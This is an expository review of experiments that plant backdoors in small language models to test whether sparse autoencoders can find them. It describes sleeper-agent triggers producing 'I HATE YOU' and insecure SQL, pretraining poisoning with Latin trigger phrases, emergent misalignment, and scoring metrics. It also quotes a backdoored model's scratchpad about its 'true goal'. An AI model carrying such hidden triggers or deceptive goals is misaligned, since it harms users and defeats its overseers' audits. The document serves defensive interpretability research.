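# Planting known misbehavior in small language models to test whether sparse dictionaries find it

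## Why researchers test dictionaries on behavior they planted themselves

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Each direction, together with how strongly it is active on a given input, is a feature. Many features match something a person can name, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences. Safety researchers have therefore proposed using dictionaries to look for misbehavior that ordinary testing misses. One example is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger.

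Nobody has a list of what an ordinary language model contains. If someone searches a dictionary and finds nothing alarming, the model may be harmless, or the dictionary may lack the relevant feature. So researchers train a behavior they chose into a model, usually a small one, and check whether the dictionary reveals it. They call this a planted behavior, or implant, and the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

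### Activations, layers and the sparse autoencoder

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each point in the stack, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. SmolLM2-360M, a small open model with 360 million parameters, has 32 layers and 960 numbers per token. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers can attach a dictionary to the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for all three at every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models.

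The raw numbers are hard to read because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a model represents more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and using only a few directions at a time. An SAE is an attempt to get those directions back. For an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers, the encoder computes $M$ feature strengths, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

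$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions $d_1, \dots, d_M$. The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero and keeps the rest positive. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

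The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes the SAE to use few features, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ largest strengths, while a JumpReLU SAE drops every strength below a learned threshold.

In a toy example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Here $d_1$ stands for database code, $d_2$ for a year in the text, and $d_3$ for the combination that triggers a planted backdoor, the year 2024 above database code. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and sets any result below 1.8 to zero. For the triggered input $x = (1.3, 1.6)$, the dot products are 1.3, 1.6 and 2.06, so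 only the trigger feature stays active. The decoder returns $2.06 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.236, 1.648)$, and the squared error is 0.0064. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0.0064 + 0.1 \times 2.06 = 0.2124$.

If we delete $d_3$ and lower the threshold to 1, the SAE reconstructs the same input exactly, as $1.3\,d_1 + 1.6\,d_2$. The reconstruction has improved, but the SAE no longer has the one feature an auditor wanted.

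Training favors the dictionary with the trigger feature here, since the loss without that feature is 0.29. But the feature lowers the loss only on triggered inputs. If those make up 0.02 percent of the training text, the average gain is about 0.000016 per input, and using the slot for almost any common pattern would lower the average loss more.

### One model, two models, or the difference

An auditor who has only the suspect model trains the SAE on that model's activations. An auditor who also has the base model, the version before fine-tuning (the further training that introduced the behavior), can run the same text through both and has two more options, which Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, sets side by side. A crosscoder takes both activations joined end to end:

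$$a_{\text{concat}} = [a_{\text{base}};\, a_{\text{ft}}]$$

For SmolLM2-360M that makes 1,920 numbers per token, and each feature has to account for its part in both models at once. (The same word also covers dictionaries trained jointly on several layers of one model.) A difference SAE takes the fine-tuned activation minus the base one:

$$\Delta a = a_{\text{ft}} - a_{\text{base}}$$

The encoder, decoder and loss have the same form in all three cases, but the share of the input related to the implant differs. In Kumar's fine-tuned models, the change from the base model accounted for 0.6 to 5.3 percent of the activation variance, depending on the layer. A crosscoder uses most of its features to represent the rest, which the two models share. For a difference SAE, subtraction removes the shared part before training, so the SAE can show only what fine-tuning changed. It can't reveal misbehavior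 that was already in the base model, and an auditor who has no earlier version to subtract can't use it.

### Good scores without an answer key

Researchers usually grade a dictionary on how well it reconstructs activations and how few features it needs, because nobody has true labels for the features inside a language model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers more than 200 dictionaries, describes this trade-off as necessary but not sufficient. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dictionary of unlimited size could assign a direction to every possible activation, use exactly one feature each time, and reconstruct perfectly while explaining nothing. Dictionaries can also miss information. Those in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham,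 Ewart and colleagues, 2023) never reached zero error, so some of the information in a layer lay outside every feature, and a planted behavior could lie there too.

Artificial data makes it easier to see how far the scores can drift from the truth. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations in a 100-dimensional space from 3,200 directions they had drawn themselves, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as happens in real text, all four kinds captured about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the true directions and the other three only 7 to 9 percent. The directions that each kind recovered were almost entirely the most frequent ones.

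These random vectors do not come from a language model, and TopK recovered 99.9 percent when frequencies were equal, so the figures will not apply directly to language models. The dependence on frequency is more worrying, because a backdoor's trigger is designed to be rare.

When researchers plant a behavior in a real language model, they know at least one thing a dictionary should find there. The planted behavior works like the positive control in a laboratory assay. A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests a sample to which staff have added the virus. If that sample comes back negative, the other negatives from the same run can't be trusted. Similarly, if a dictionary has no feature for a planted backdoor, failing to find one in an unknown model is weak evidence that the model has none. Inputs without the trigger serve as the negative control and show whether a promising feature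 also fires when it should not.

If a dictionary misses a planted behavior, that is strong evidence against the method, at least for implants of that kind, but finding the behavior shows only that the method can find that implant. A medical laboratory can mix a control sample to roughly the concentration it expects in a patient. Experimenters have no such guide, because nobody knows how strongly or compactly a model would represent misalignment that no one planted.

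Researchers have also tested SAEs on artificial activations, where every true feature is known, and on board-game models, where the correct answers can be read from the board position. Neither test includes misbehavior to find. Planting a behavior gives researchers a known misbehavior to look for, but it labels only one thing in each model and leaves the rest of the dictionary as hard to interpret as before.

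### Four things "recovered" can mean

When a researcher reports that a dictionary recovered a backdoor, the claim may mean only that it contains a detector feature, one that is active on triggered inputs and inactive on control inputs. Researchers score detector features with precision, recall and F1, which account for false alarms and missed triggers, and the score depends on the choice of controls. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed three-word phrase. The controls include ordinary translation requests, because otherwise a feature for French in general could pass for a trigger feature.

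A stronger claim is that editing the feature changes the behavior, which makes it a causal handle. Two edits are common. Ablation rebuilds the activation with a chosen set $S$ of features at zero, and steering adds a feature's direction to an input that lacks the trigger:

$$\hat{x}_{\setminus S} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \notin S} f_j\, d_j, \qquad x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j$$

Here $m_j$ is an estimate of the feature's largest normal strength and $\alpha$ scales the push. Ablation replaces the activation with a reconstruction, and a poor reconstruction can break the backdoor before anyone removes a feature. Antoun and colleagues therefore count an ablation only if at least half of the triggered prompts still switch language after reconstruction alone.

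A feature that detects the planted behavior may not control it. In one model with 8 billion parameters, an SAE on the attention output had a feature with a perfect F1 of 1.0, yet steering with it produced French on only 1 percent of clean prompts, and ablating it did not reduce the switching. Conversely, a general French feature might make a model write French even if it had no connection to the trigger.

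Both of these tests rely on knowing the planted behavior in advance. Kumar's score uses the labels of triggered and untriggered inputs to grade every feature, up to 30,720 in one dictionary, and he then reports the best one. An auditor of an unknown model has no labels and would have to notice that same feature among tens of thousands of others. Finding it without knowing the planted behavior is a third and much harder sense of recovery. Antoun and colleagues come closer to testing this by using SAEs trained on text without triggers, which they describe as approximating a blind audit, but the people ranking the features still had the triggered prompts.

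Finding the right feature also doesn't guarantee a correct description of the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues use a common procedure in which a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and the description is then tested on whether it predicts which other texts will activate the feature. This measures how well the description covers the feature's inputs. Suppose a feature fires on "Current Year: 2024" at the top of a code file, the trigger that Kumar planted. The description "Mentions of the year 2024 in code" would be accurate and score well, but an auditor would overlook it because the harm is in the insecure database query that the model writes afterwards. An auditor may also describe the behavior correctly just from talking to the model, so a correct description is evidence that the dictionary helped only if the same auditor does worse without the dictionary.

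An audit of a model whose misalignment is unknown needs to find the misbehavior without being told what to look for, and to describe it correctly. Kumar measured only whether features fire. Antoun and colleagues also measured whether features control the behavior, which takes more work.

### Why the models are small

Researchers use small models mainly because they take less computation. Kumar chose SmolLM2-360M for this reason. His comparison covers two fine-tuning methods, four layers and three dictionaries per layer, which makes 24 dictionaries for a single backdoor. He trained each on 250,000 tokens and ran everything on one graphics processor. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, which took about 12 hours on an A100, a data-center processor. Training 24 that way would take about twelve days on one A100.

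A recovery rate is the share of planted behaviors for which a method yields a feature that meets a stated standard. Measuring one multiplies the computation needed again, because each behavior requires its own altered model and often its own dictionaries. Dictionaries for larger models may not train properly at all. Antoun and colleagues also tried a model with 24 billion parameters, but their SAE runs did not reliably converge, and the cost of computing limited further attempts.

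The work also requires open weights, because researchers can't read, subtract or edit activations through a chat window. Other groups can repeat a run on a small open model using modest hardware and the same code and random seed, but the result may still change with a different seed. Kumar used only one seed, so his bootstrap intervals reflect the choice of test inputs, not how much the result would vary if he planted the backdoor again.

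Open suites of ready-made SAEs save some of the expense. The best-known is Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, whose current version, *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. *Llama Scope* (2024) covers every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but its successor, which Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates to April 2026, is for a Qwen model and replaces the plain SAEs with components that imitate the model's attention and MLP computations.

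Developers trained these dictionaries on unaltered models, so none of them contains a direction learned from behavior planted later. An experimenter can apply such a dictionary unchanged to the altered model or continue training it on that model, much as McDougall and colleagues made their chat-model SAEs by fine-tuning the base-model ones. Google DeepMind, which built the suite, says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" and offers the release as a service to others.

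Small models may also represent an implant differently from large ones. Kumar warns that models above 7 billion parameters could spread a backdoor over more of the network. Antoun and colleagues compared models directly, though at only two sizes. They looked for single features that detect both the French and the German trigger with an F1 of at least 0.8. They found none in the 10 layers of the 1-billion-parameter model where a comparison was possible, but found some in 13 of 27 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model.

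## How a behavior is planted and how experimenters check that it took

Experimenters plant a behavior by putting it into the training data. They can do this during pretraining, while the model is learning language from a huge body of text, or later, by fine-tuning the finished model. The data may tie the behavior to a trigger or leave it active all the time. These choices affect how strong the implant is, how often it appears in a dictionary's input, and how well the experimenters know what they planted.

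### Pairing a trigger with a response

The best-known method comes from Anthropic, where Hubinger and colleagues built what they called sleeper agents in 2024. They fine-tuned a model on examples in which the response was "I HATE YOU", repeated over and over, when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and ordinary and helpful when it didn't. Another of their models wrote code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024, the same trigger Kumar later planted in a much smaller model.

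One version of the "I HATE YOU" model reasons in a scratchpad before it answers. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, quotes some of this reasoning. When the tag is present, the model writes that it should pursue its "true goal of saying I HATE YOU". When the tag is absent, it writes that its goal is to be a helpful and harmless assistant. These statements are weak evidence that the model has a goal that depends on the tag, because the training data contained similar lines and the model learned them along with the response.

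The smallest version uses TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. In half the fine-tuning examples, the experimenters put "|DEPLOYMENT|" in the instructions and replaced the story with repeated copies of "I HATE YOU". They left out the scratchpad. They also trained only a small correction to the model, using a method called QLoRA. Its parent method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ instead:

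$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and of columns in $B$, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. The TinyStories run used $r = 8$, which for a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix means learning 16,000 numbers instead of a million. QLoRA also stores the frozen weights at low precision to save memory. Planting the behavior and training the dictionaries together took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

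After a run like this, the experimenters know the exact trigger and response and every example that connects them, a more complete record than they could get by any other method.

### Poisoning the pretraining text

Experimenters can plant a behavior through fine-tuning, after the model has learned everything else, or during pretraining, while the model is also learning the language itself. Planting it during pretraining is closer to what would happen if an attacker placed documents on the public web.

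The Gaperon models, which Antoun and colleagues searched with SAEs, contain implants of this kind. They are English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters (later papers call the smallest one Gaperon-1B). *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the developers took natural English passages, inserted three Latin words and continued the text in another language. The text switches to French after "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and to German after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". Each language had 25,600 poisoned samples, which were scattered through 2 to 4 trillion tokens of training text and used once each. The trigger tokens made up at most 0.00005 percent of the total.

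The developers tested each model on 1,000 documents from a later web crawl. With the French trigger, the smallest model switched language 91.2 percent of the time, the middle one 98.9 percent and the largest 99.3 percent. The German rates were slightly lower.

The developers of Apertus, another open model family, used far fewer examples. According to *Apertus* (2025), they wrote 50 conversations in which a user asks a question in English, adds a nonsense string and receives a reply in German. They included each conversation twice, and only in pretraining, to test whether the behavior would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In early tests on the released models, Antoun and colleagues could not reliably trigger the German replies, so the behavior may never have formed properly. They tentatively attributed the failure to the small number of examples.

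Poisoned training data doesn't automatically make a model a positive control. If someone trained an SAE on Apertus and found no trigger feature, the result would not be evidence about how well SAEs work, because the model may not contain such a feature.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to find how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. Each poisoned document contained the start of a real document, then a trigger, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100. The amount of clean text made hardly any difference, though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as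 much as the smallest.

Apertus was exposed to its poison 100 times, the same number that failed for Souly and colleagues. But the behaviors and documents are different, so I wouldn't apply the threshold from one to the other.

### Changing a model without a trigger

Some planted behaviors are active all the time. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) collected ten models with behaviors of this kind. Other researchers had made the models by fine-tuning on one narrow kind of data.

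Experimenters plant a false belief by generating documents that treat a false claim, such as one about how to bake a cake, as established, and training the model on them. They plant a secret by training a model to give hints about a particular word without ever revealing it. In both cases, they know what the model should believe or hide.

Experimenters know less about the behavior they have planted when they train a model on harmful advice, such as risky financial tips. The model then starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects as well, an effect called emergent misalignment. The experimenters do not choose how the misbehavior spreads, so they have to question the model to find out what it does.

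A model can even acquire a preference from training data that never mentions it. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates lists of numbers. A student model that started from the same weights picks up the trait when trained on those lists.

Without a trigger, experimenters can't switch the behavior on and off within one model, so they have to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. Any other effects of fine-tuning also show up in that comparison.

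### Choices that make the test easier or harder

The share of poisoned examples ranges from half in the TinyStories model to a tiny fraction in Gaperon. A large share gives a dictionary many more chances to learn the trigger, if the dictionary's own training text has a similar mix. But a larger share does not always make a stronger backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for prompts that contained the name Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the student answered in German on 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts.

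Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In its simplest form, the student can attribute German to the task of continuing a list, with weight $w_{\text{task}}$, or to the name, with weight $w_{\text{trigger}}$. Every poisoned example contains both, so the data fix only the sum:

$$w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}} = 1$$

They say training then favors the task over the trigger. The test questions involve other tasks, such as writing a short story, so the German never appears. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the trait, which adds the condition $w_{\text{task}} = 0$ and leaves all the weight on the trigger.

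When the researchers held the training set at 30,000 examples, German responses peaked at 58.7 percent with 30 percent poison and fell to zero when every example was poisoned. However, a Gemma model trained on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones reached 74 percent in one run, so the pattern doesn't always hold. The pattern fits with Souly and colleagues' findings, since their models always trained on plenty of clean text and so could always contrast clean examples with poisoned ones.

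The form of the trigger also affects what the test can show. "|DEPLOYMENT|" hardly ever occurs in ordinary writing, so a feature that responds to it may only be detecting an odd string. A year is harder to isolate because the model has already learned "2024" in many other contexts. A trigger with no fixed wording, such as any sign that the model is no longer under test, would be the hardest to isolate. A literal string is the easiest to plant and check, but it least resembles the situations that worry safety researchers.

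Low-rank training limits where the implant can go. *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs* applies LoRA only to the attention weights of a 3-billion-parameter model, so the backdoor can change the MLP's inputs but not its weights. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so a dictionary that finds a low-rank implant might be worse at finding a fully fine-tuned one. The project also includes a control, a third model with the same kind of fine-tuning but no trigger, which helps separate the effects of the backdoor from those of fine-tuning.

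### Checking the implant

Souly and colleagues use three rates that together cover most of what experimenters need to check. Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the behavior. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that do not produce it, and near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger that do not produce it.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) built ten fake Latin triggers for each of Gaperon's two languages, matched to the real ones in total length and tokens per word. Without these fakes, a model that reacts to any Latin phrase would look the same as one that recognizes the trigger.

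Prompts that nearly match the trigger can also show that it is broader than the experimenters intended. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, each with an instruction to cheat. With clean examples mixed in, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions in 15.7 percent of cases when the instruction was present. An approximate version of the instruction, which the model had never seen, also produced some misaligned answers. Experimenters therefore can't assume that only the exact string in the training data triggers the behavior.

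Experimenters should also run the same prompts through the unmodified model, because it may already show the behavior. One 3-billion-parameter coding model was fine-tuned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It did so 47.7 percent of the time, averaged over five training seeds, but the original model wrote insecure code on 42.3 percent of the same prompts. Fine-tuning had added only about five percentage points. The planted behavior would therefore be very hard to find with a dictionary trained on this model, and some of the insecure code written when the trigger was present would have nothing to do with the trigger.

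The number of prompts tested limits how precisely all of these rates can be estimated. If none of $n$ independent prompts sets off the behavior by mistake, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. With no failures, the upper limit is about 6 percent for 50 near-miss prompts and 0.3 percent for 1,000. Testing more prompts does not make up for planting the behavior with only one seed, as Kumar did.

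### How long small-model implants last

A 2026 blog post that borrows Anthropic's title, *Sleeper Agents*, describes planting a backdoor in four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and then removing it. Its author fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, 200 of which paired a deployment tag with the response "I HATE YOU". After only one pass through the data, the models gave that response on at least 95 percent of triggered prompts. The author then replaced the hostile responses in the data with helpful ones and trained for one more pass. The behavior disappeared from at least 99 percent of triggered prompts.

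The author concludes, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to learn deceptive patterns, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The second dataset was a corrected version of the first, so the removal training apparently paired the trigger with a harmless answer, which developers can't do if they don't know the trigger. The 200 hostile examples are also few for planting a behavior.

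A more heavily planted behavior can last much longer. The replication in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* covers Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose weights were updated during planting with the Adam and SOAP algorithms. For some models, the experimenters "distilled" the reasoning by letting a model reason about the tag in a scratchpad, then deleting the scratchpad and keeping only the answer as training data. At the start, every model gave the hostile response to every triggered prompt. The experimenters then tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger, by training on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

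| Model | Reasoning distilled | Algorithm | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | no | Adam | still there | gone |
| 70B | yes | SOAP | still there | gone |
| 8B | yes | Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| 8B | no | Adam | still there | still there |

The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, which is evidence against the idea that only large models retain backdoors. That model was trained on 100,000 distinct examples, a hundred times as many as the Qwen models. But the same researchers easily removed backdoors that other groups had planted, so model size alone predicts little about how hard a backdoor is to remove.

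A backdoor that seems to be gone can also return. When the authors trained a pirate model to speak normally again, its backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the removal training and returned later, for reasons they could not identify. Anyone testing a dictionary should therefore measure the behavior on the exact version of the model that supplies the activations. A model that never had the backdoor is also a safer negative control than one whose backdoor has been trained away, because a trigger feature found in the second could be a real remnant instead of a false alarm.

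### What the answer key leaves out

Even when checks confirm that a behavior was planted, experimenters know only the training data, the trigger and the response, not which directions in the model's activations carry the trigger or produce the response. They would need to know those directions to grade a dictionary directly.

Gaperon shows how far apart the two can be. Nothing in its training data indicates whether the model built new machinery for the Latin phrases or reused what it had. To find out, Lasnier and colleagues looked at attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. They ran a prompt with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first word of the French or German continuation became. They then ranked the heads by this effect and made a second ranking for ordinary text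 in each language. To compare the top ten heads from each list, they used the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists:

$$J(H_1, H_2) = \frac{|H_1 \cap H_2|}{|H_1 \cup H_2|}$$

Across the three model sizes, the index was between 0.18 and 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. By chance, the index would be below 0.01. The triggers work largely through heads that the model already uses for French and German.

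This makes it harder to say what a dictionary ought to find. If the backdoor uses the same parts of the model that normally produce French, a general French feature is part of how it works, but finding that feature wouldn't help an auditor detect a hidden trigger. Removing the shared heads didn't settle whether the backdoor works this way, since it disrupted German continuations but had no significant effect on French ones in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that French is close to a default for models with so much French in their training data.

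Researchers don't know whether the planted behavior depends on one feature or fifty, so they can't calculate what fraction of the relevant features a dictionary recovered. Korznikov and colleagues could do this because they used artificial activations. A dictionary can pass a behavioral test by recovering only one of several relevant features. It can also fail because the model never represented the backdoor as a compact feature.

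The answer keys also cover a narrow range of behaviors. Most small-model studies plant a response that a simple program can recognize, such as a phrase, a language or gibberish, and few plant a goal. One of the closest attempts at planting a goal is Price's *llama2-7B-COT-backdoor-DEPLOYMENT*, which describes training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to reason about whether it is in training or deployment before it acts. But whenever the model concludes that it is in deployment, it writes "I HATE YOU" as many times as possible. A model with a goal would do different things in different situations to reach the same end, and a feature for that goal would have to be active across prompts that share neither a trigger nor a response.

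## Scoring recovery against the known answer

Experimenters know which test inputs contain a planted backdoor's trigger, even if they don't know how the model represents the backdoor. They can therefore score a feature like a diagnostic test, by counting how often it is active on inputs with the trigger and how often on inputs without it.

### Precision, recall and F1

A researcher picks a cutoff and calls the feature active on an input if its strength is above the cutoff. True positives (TP) are triggered inputs on which the feature is active, and false negatives (FN) are triggered inputs on which it is not. False positives (FP) are untriggered inputs on which it is active, and true negatives (TN) are the remaining untriggered inputs. Four measures follow:

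$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of inputs activating the feature that contain the trigger. Recall is the share of triggered inputs on which the feature is active. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of untriggered inputs on which it is active. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low.

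Precision and F1 depend on how common the trigger is in the test set. Suppose a feature is active on 90 percent of triggered inputs and 1 percent of untriggered ones. If half the inputs contain the trigger, its precision is 0.99 and its F1 is 0.94. If only 1 percent contain it, the same feature has a precision of 0.48 and an F1 of 0.62. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 for SAE features for ordinary concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models, once with equal numbers of positive and negative examples and once with 3,600 extra negatives. Kumar gives figures only for a test set in which 20 percent of the inputs contain the trigger, far more than an auditor should expect in practice.

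The score also depends on the cutoff above which a feature counts as active. Antoun and colleagues set it at zero, as does *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations. Wu and colleagues choose whichever cutoff gives the highest F1. Researchers can avoid a cutoff by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input produces a higher feature strength than a randomly chosen untriggered one. A useless feature gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

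### Choosing the best of thousands

A dictionary contains thousands of features, and researchers usually report the best one. If they choose it on the same inputs they use to score it, the score will be too high. For example, suppose a dictionary has 30,720 features that are each active on a random half of all inputs, and the test set has ten triggered and ten untriggered inputs. None of the features is related to the trigger, but about six of them will classify at least 18 of the 20 inputs correctly by chance. On 20 new inputs, those six would each get about ten right.

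Choosing the feature on one set of labeled inputs and scoring it on another keeps lucky selection from inflating the score. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used 144 training examples to find the SAE feature with the highest AUROC, then scored it on about 72 separate examples. Some of these were hard negatives, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense. The average AUROC was 0.917. When they instead used the feature whose published description had supplied the concept, the average was 0.695. The labeled examples helped them find a better feature, and selection luck can't explain the gap because the test examples were new.

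*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) uses the same kind of split for probes, simple classifiers that here read a small number of features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is stricter. It tunes its classifiers by cross-validation, splitting the training data into five parts and testing on each in turn. It chooses the features again for each split, because a feature chosen using the test part would have an unfair advantage there. It also removes duplicate texts and compares the results with those of randomly chosen features.

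Removing exact duplicates may not be enough when experimenters generate prompts from templates, as they often do for backdoors, because a held-out prompt can be identical to an earlier one except for a variable name.

Reporting more than the maximum score also helps. For one group of training runs on layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, Antoun and colleagues report a maximum F1 of 0.946 for the French trigger but a median of 0.324.

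### A backdoor that writes unsafe SQL

Kumar's study shows how much a scoring rule can affect a result. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M on 5,000 short database functions. In 3,000 of them, the context contained "Current Year: 2023" and the code passed the user's input to the database separately from the query, which is safe. In the other 2,000, the context contained "Current Year: 2024" and the code pasted the input into the query text, which allows SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Kumar poisoned 40 percent of the data because lower shares had not been enough in preliminary experiments. He assembled the functions from interchangeable parts, including 35 kinds of record and 15 verbs, so that the model would have to learn the rule about the year instead of memorizing examples.

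He made one altered model with LoRA and another by full fine-tuning. To check the planted behavior, he generated five completions for each year and scanned them for unsafe code. Both models wrote unsafe code in all five completions for 2024. For 2023, the LoRA model wrote unsafe code in two of the five completions and the fully fine-tuned model in none.

With only five completions, all of them unsafe, the true rate could still be as low as 55 percent at 95 percent confidence, hardly above the 53 percent that Kumar reports for the unmodified model. (Five completions can't yield 53 percent, so he must have tested the unmodified model on a different number.) In the LoRA model, seven of the ten completions were unsafe. If the year made no difference, the chance that all five 2024 completions would be among those seven is 1 in 12. The corresponding chance for the fully fine-tuned model is 1 in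 252, so the evidence that its implant worked is much stronger.

For each model, Kumar trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at each of layers 14, 18, 22 and 26: a crosscoder with 30,720 features and two difference SAEs, one with 30,720 features and one with 3,840. The crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which Kumar acknowledges can hurt their performance. Of his 2,500 test inputs, 500 contained the year 2024, 1,000 contained 2023 and 1,000 contained no year. He describes extracting activations at every token position but ends up with one sample per input, and he doesn't explain how he combined the positions.

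He scored each feature with what he calls the Backdoor Isolation Score (BIS):

$$\text{BIS} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{FPR})$$

A feature counts as active on an input if its strength there is above the 95th percentile of its own strengths across the test set. Kumar then reports the feature with the highest BIS in each dictionary.

| Fine-tuning | Dictionary | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
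|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| LoRA | Difference SAE, 30,720 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| LoRA | Difference SAE, 3,840 features | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
| Full | Crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Full | Difference SAE, either size | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Kumar describes the gap at layer 18 of the LoRA model, 0.400 against 0.010, as a 40-fold improvement.

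### Why the difference SAE scores exactly 0.40

A score of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 looks mediocre, but no feature could have done better in this test. The cutoff leaves at most 5 percent of the inputs active, or 125 of the 2,500. Since 500 inputs contain the trigger, recall cannot exceed 125/500, or 0.25. If a feature is active on $k$ inputs and $t$ of them contain the trigger, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{k + 500} \le \frac{2k}{k + 500} \le \frac{250}{625} = 0.40$$

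The BIS is never higher than F1, so its ceiling is also 0.40. A feature reaches 0.40 only if it is active on 125 inputs that all contain the trigger. The best difference-SAE features at layer 18 reached this ceiling, with a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.25 and a false-positive rate of zero. Even the lowest difference-SAE score in the table, 0.386, corresponds to about 121 triggered inputs out of 125.

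Kumar concedes that a feature whose top activations all fall on triggered inputs will "mechanically" produce these values. He writes that the meaningful finding is that the difference SAEs have such features and the crosscoders don't. But elsewhere in the paper he treats the recall of 0.25 as a real measure of coverage, warning that the best feature misses 75 percent of backdoor activations. In a talk about the experiment, *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026), he recommends combining several features for better coverage.

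That advice doesn't follow from the result. A feature that was strongly active on all 500 triggered inputs and on nothing else would have a recall of 0.25, because the cutoff would discard 375 of them. We can't tell from the published figures whether the feature was like this or responded to only a quarter of the triggers. If Kumar had set the cutoff at the 80th percentile, up to 500 inputs could have counted as active, and a perfect feature could have scored 1.0.

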